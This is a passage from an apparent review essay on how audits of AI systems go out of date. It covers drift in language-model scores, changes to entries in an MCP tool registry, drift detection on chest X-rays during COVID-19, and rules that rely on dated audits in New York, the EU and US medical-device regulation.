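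Chen and colleagues took measurements on only two dates, so they could not tell how scores changed in between. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT through the same year and found that its scores moved in steps, from March to April and again from June to July, and stayed stable in between. On questions about Wikipedia passages, its score fell from 58.1% to 48.2% between March and April. If changes arrive in steps, an audit's age is a poor measure of its validity, because a result can hold for months and then become outdated within a day.

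More recent models can change as quickly. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

### New releases under an old brand name

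A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when the model changes, but it risks carrying an old score over to a new release with the same brand name. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored three successive releases each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each test had 200 fixed questions, each asked in three wordings.

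Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one release to the next. Fan and colleagues estimate that sampling noise alone would produce a change of about 2.2 points. Of the changes, 47.5% were for the worse, so a newer release was not reliably safer or more truthful.

The changes varied widely in size. Mistral's scores moved by an average of 3.7 points and Qwen's by 11.3. Four of the 40 changes account for a third of the total movement. On a test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0% over three releases, so an auditor who compared only the first and third would have thought it was stable.

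These figures do not measure how quickly a score becomes outdated. Two Yi models of different sizes, released at the same time, have scores that are 8.9 points apart on average. A score remains accurate for the exact model tested, however old it is, but it is weak evidence about the next model with that name.

Some of the movement in scores may come from the format of the answers, as it did with GPT-4. The software cut every answer off after 64 tokens, and one of the three wordings asked the model to reason first, with the last option letter it mentioned counted as its answer. A release that gives longer explanations could reach the limit before finishing and lose points without being less truthful. Fan and colleagues did not keep the individual answers, so this cannot be checked. They also used altered versions of four of the five tests, tested no model above 12 billion parameters, and do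 not claim that the result carries over to commercial services.

### A registry in which most entries never changed

Many AI agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Its official registry lists each tool server with a description of at most 100 characters, and security scanners read these descriptions to flag suspicious servers. To find out how long the descriptions stay current, Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 states of the registry from an 89-day period between April and July 2026.

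Of the entries observed often enough to judge, 75.2% never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Because the same entries changed repeatedly, the common method of projecting the daily rate over a longer period overestimates how many entries change. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If the changes had fallen on random entries, 36% would have changed at least once within 30 days, but the measured share was 11.9%. In an extreme case, one entry in 100 changes every day and the other 99 never do. Only one entry then changes within a month, but projecting the 1% daily rate as if changes were random gives about a quarter of the entries.

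Bharti tested whether re-audits could focus on the entries that had changed most in the past, by ranking entries on their history and checking how many later changes the top 5% would have covered. For descriptions, the top 5% included only about 20% of the known entries that later changed. A past change made another nearly five times as likely, but only 5% of the entries had any past change in their description, so the ranking had little information about the rest. About half of the changes also fell on entries that had joined after the ranking, and new entries change more often than old ones.

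Bharti instead recommends that the scanner store a hash of the text it checked, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and check an entry again as soon as the hash no longer matches. For 19,000 entries, this takes about 39 rechecks a day. A periodic sweep of the whole registry covers the rest, at about 2,700 checks a day if it runs weekly.

Bharti also examined the stored verdicts of a deployed scanner. About 4% of them (747) referred to text that was no longer published. Half of these had been out of date from the beginning because the scanner was reading a delayed copy of the registry, a fault that no schedule of repeat audits would prevent. The verdicts are not public, so outsiders cannot verify these counts.

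A server's operator can change what a tool does without changing its description, and the registry data would not show it. The 75.2% figure applies only to descriptions, so it gives no reason to stop testing the tools.

### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Hospital software often stays the same while the patients change. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived, using a classifier for 14 conditions. They tracked how well the classifier ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, and separately tested whether the images and the classifier's outputs still resembled the earlier ones.

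The ranking measure barely changed during the first wave. The drift detector raised one alarm some time after the wave began and another some time after it ended. So the first accuracy result still held for the 14 conditions, although the patients had clearly changed.

If the hospital cares only about those 14 conditions, the alarm was unnecessary. But Kore and colleagues argue that a score averaged over known conditions cannot show how a classifier handles a new disease, and they recommend using drift alarms to decide when to measure performance again. In their other experiments, scores for single conditions also showed shifts that were not visible in the averages.

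The detector was not very sensitive. In an experiment that added male patients to the sample, 4,000 images were enough to detect a 40% increase, but 500 never were. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied by age. The detector caught a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients aged 65 or over had to reach 30% before it was detected. Kore and colleagues repeated the test over time at the 5% level without correcting for the repetition, so some alarms would have occurred without any drift.

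In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered a chest X-ray model's internal signals in a way that left every output practically unchanged, yet a monitor of those signals raised an alarm in all six trials. By contrast, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, reports that updating a model in response to drift alarms significantly improved its performance during the pandemic.

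### Rules that rely on dated audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, a bias audit of a hiring tool is valid for up to a year, even if the tool has changed since. The law doesn't cover venture funding, but Facchini's results can illustrate how the law's measure would behave.

The city's rules divide the share of applicants selected from each group by the share selected from the most selected group. They cover sex and race, not university, but an auditor could apply the same ratio to the two kinds of university. GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so its ratio would be 1.00 both times, despite the gap of thousands of euros. DeepSeek's ratio would fall from about 0.89 for the original to 0.63 for the successor. The law sets no pass mark, but a common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. A company that moved to the successor in August 2026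 could still have shown a good result from the previous September.

A shorter deadline would only partly help, because a provider can redirect a model name 24 days after an audit. A rule could instead require a new audit whenever the model changes, much as Bharti's scanner checks an entry when its hash changes. But a company that calls a model by name has no hash of the weights, and Claude's premium changed while the reported version stayed the same. The rule would therefore also have to require the company to repeat a fixed test between announced changes.

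The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, after a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that was not planned for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the company that offers the system must also collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in service.

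A company cannot assess a modification if it does not know that its supplier has changed the model inside the system. Even when it knows, it often has to take measurements before it can judge whether the change affects compliance. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model. The Act does require the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement covering the information and technical access the maker needs. That agreement could include a notice period. Without one, detecting the change depends on whether the company's own monitoring includes a test that would reveal it.

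In the US, a medical device maker that wants advance approval for changes submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the planned changes, the tests each one must pass and the expected effects on benefit and risk. A maker of X-ray software might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if it still finds a stated share of pneumonia cases in fresh test images. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make that change without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

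Such a plan provides evidence for each new version, which a yearly audit does not. It works best when the maker controls the model, because if another company can alter a device's language model without notice, the maker may be unable to run the promised tests before the change takes effect. The plan also doesn't cover changes in the patients. Even if the Ontario classifier had stayed exactly as approved during the first wave of COVID-19, only measurements on current patients could have shown whether its old accuracy still applied.
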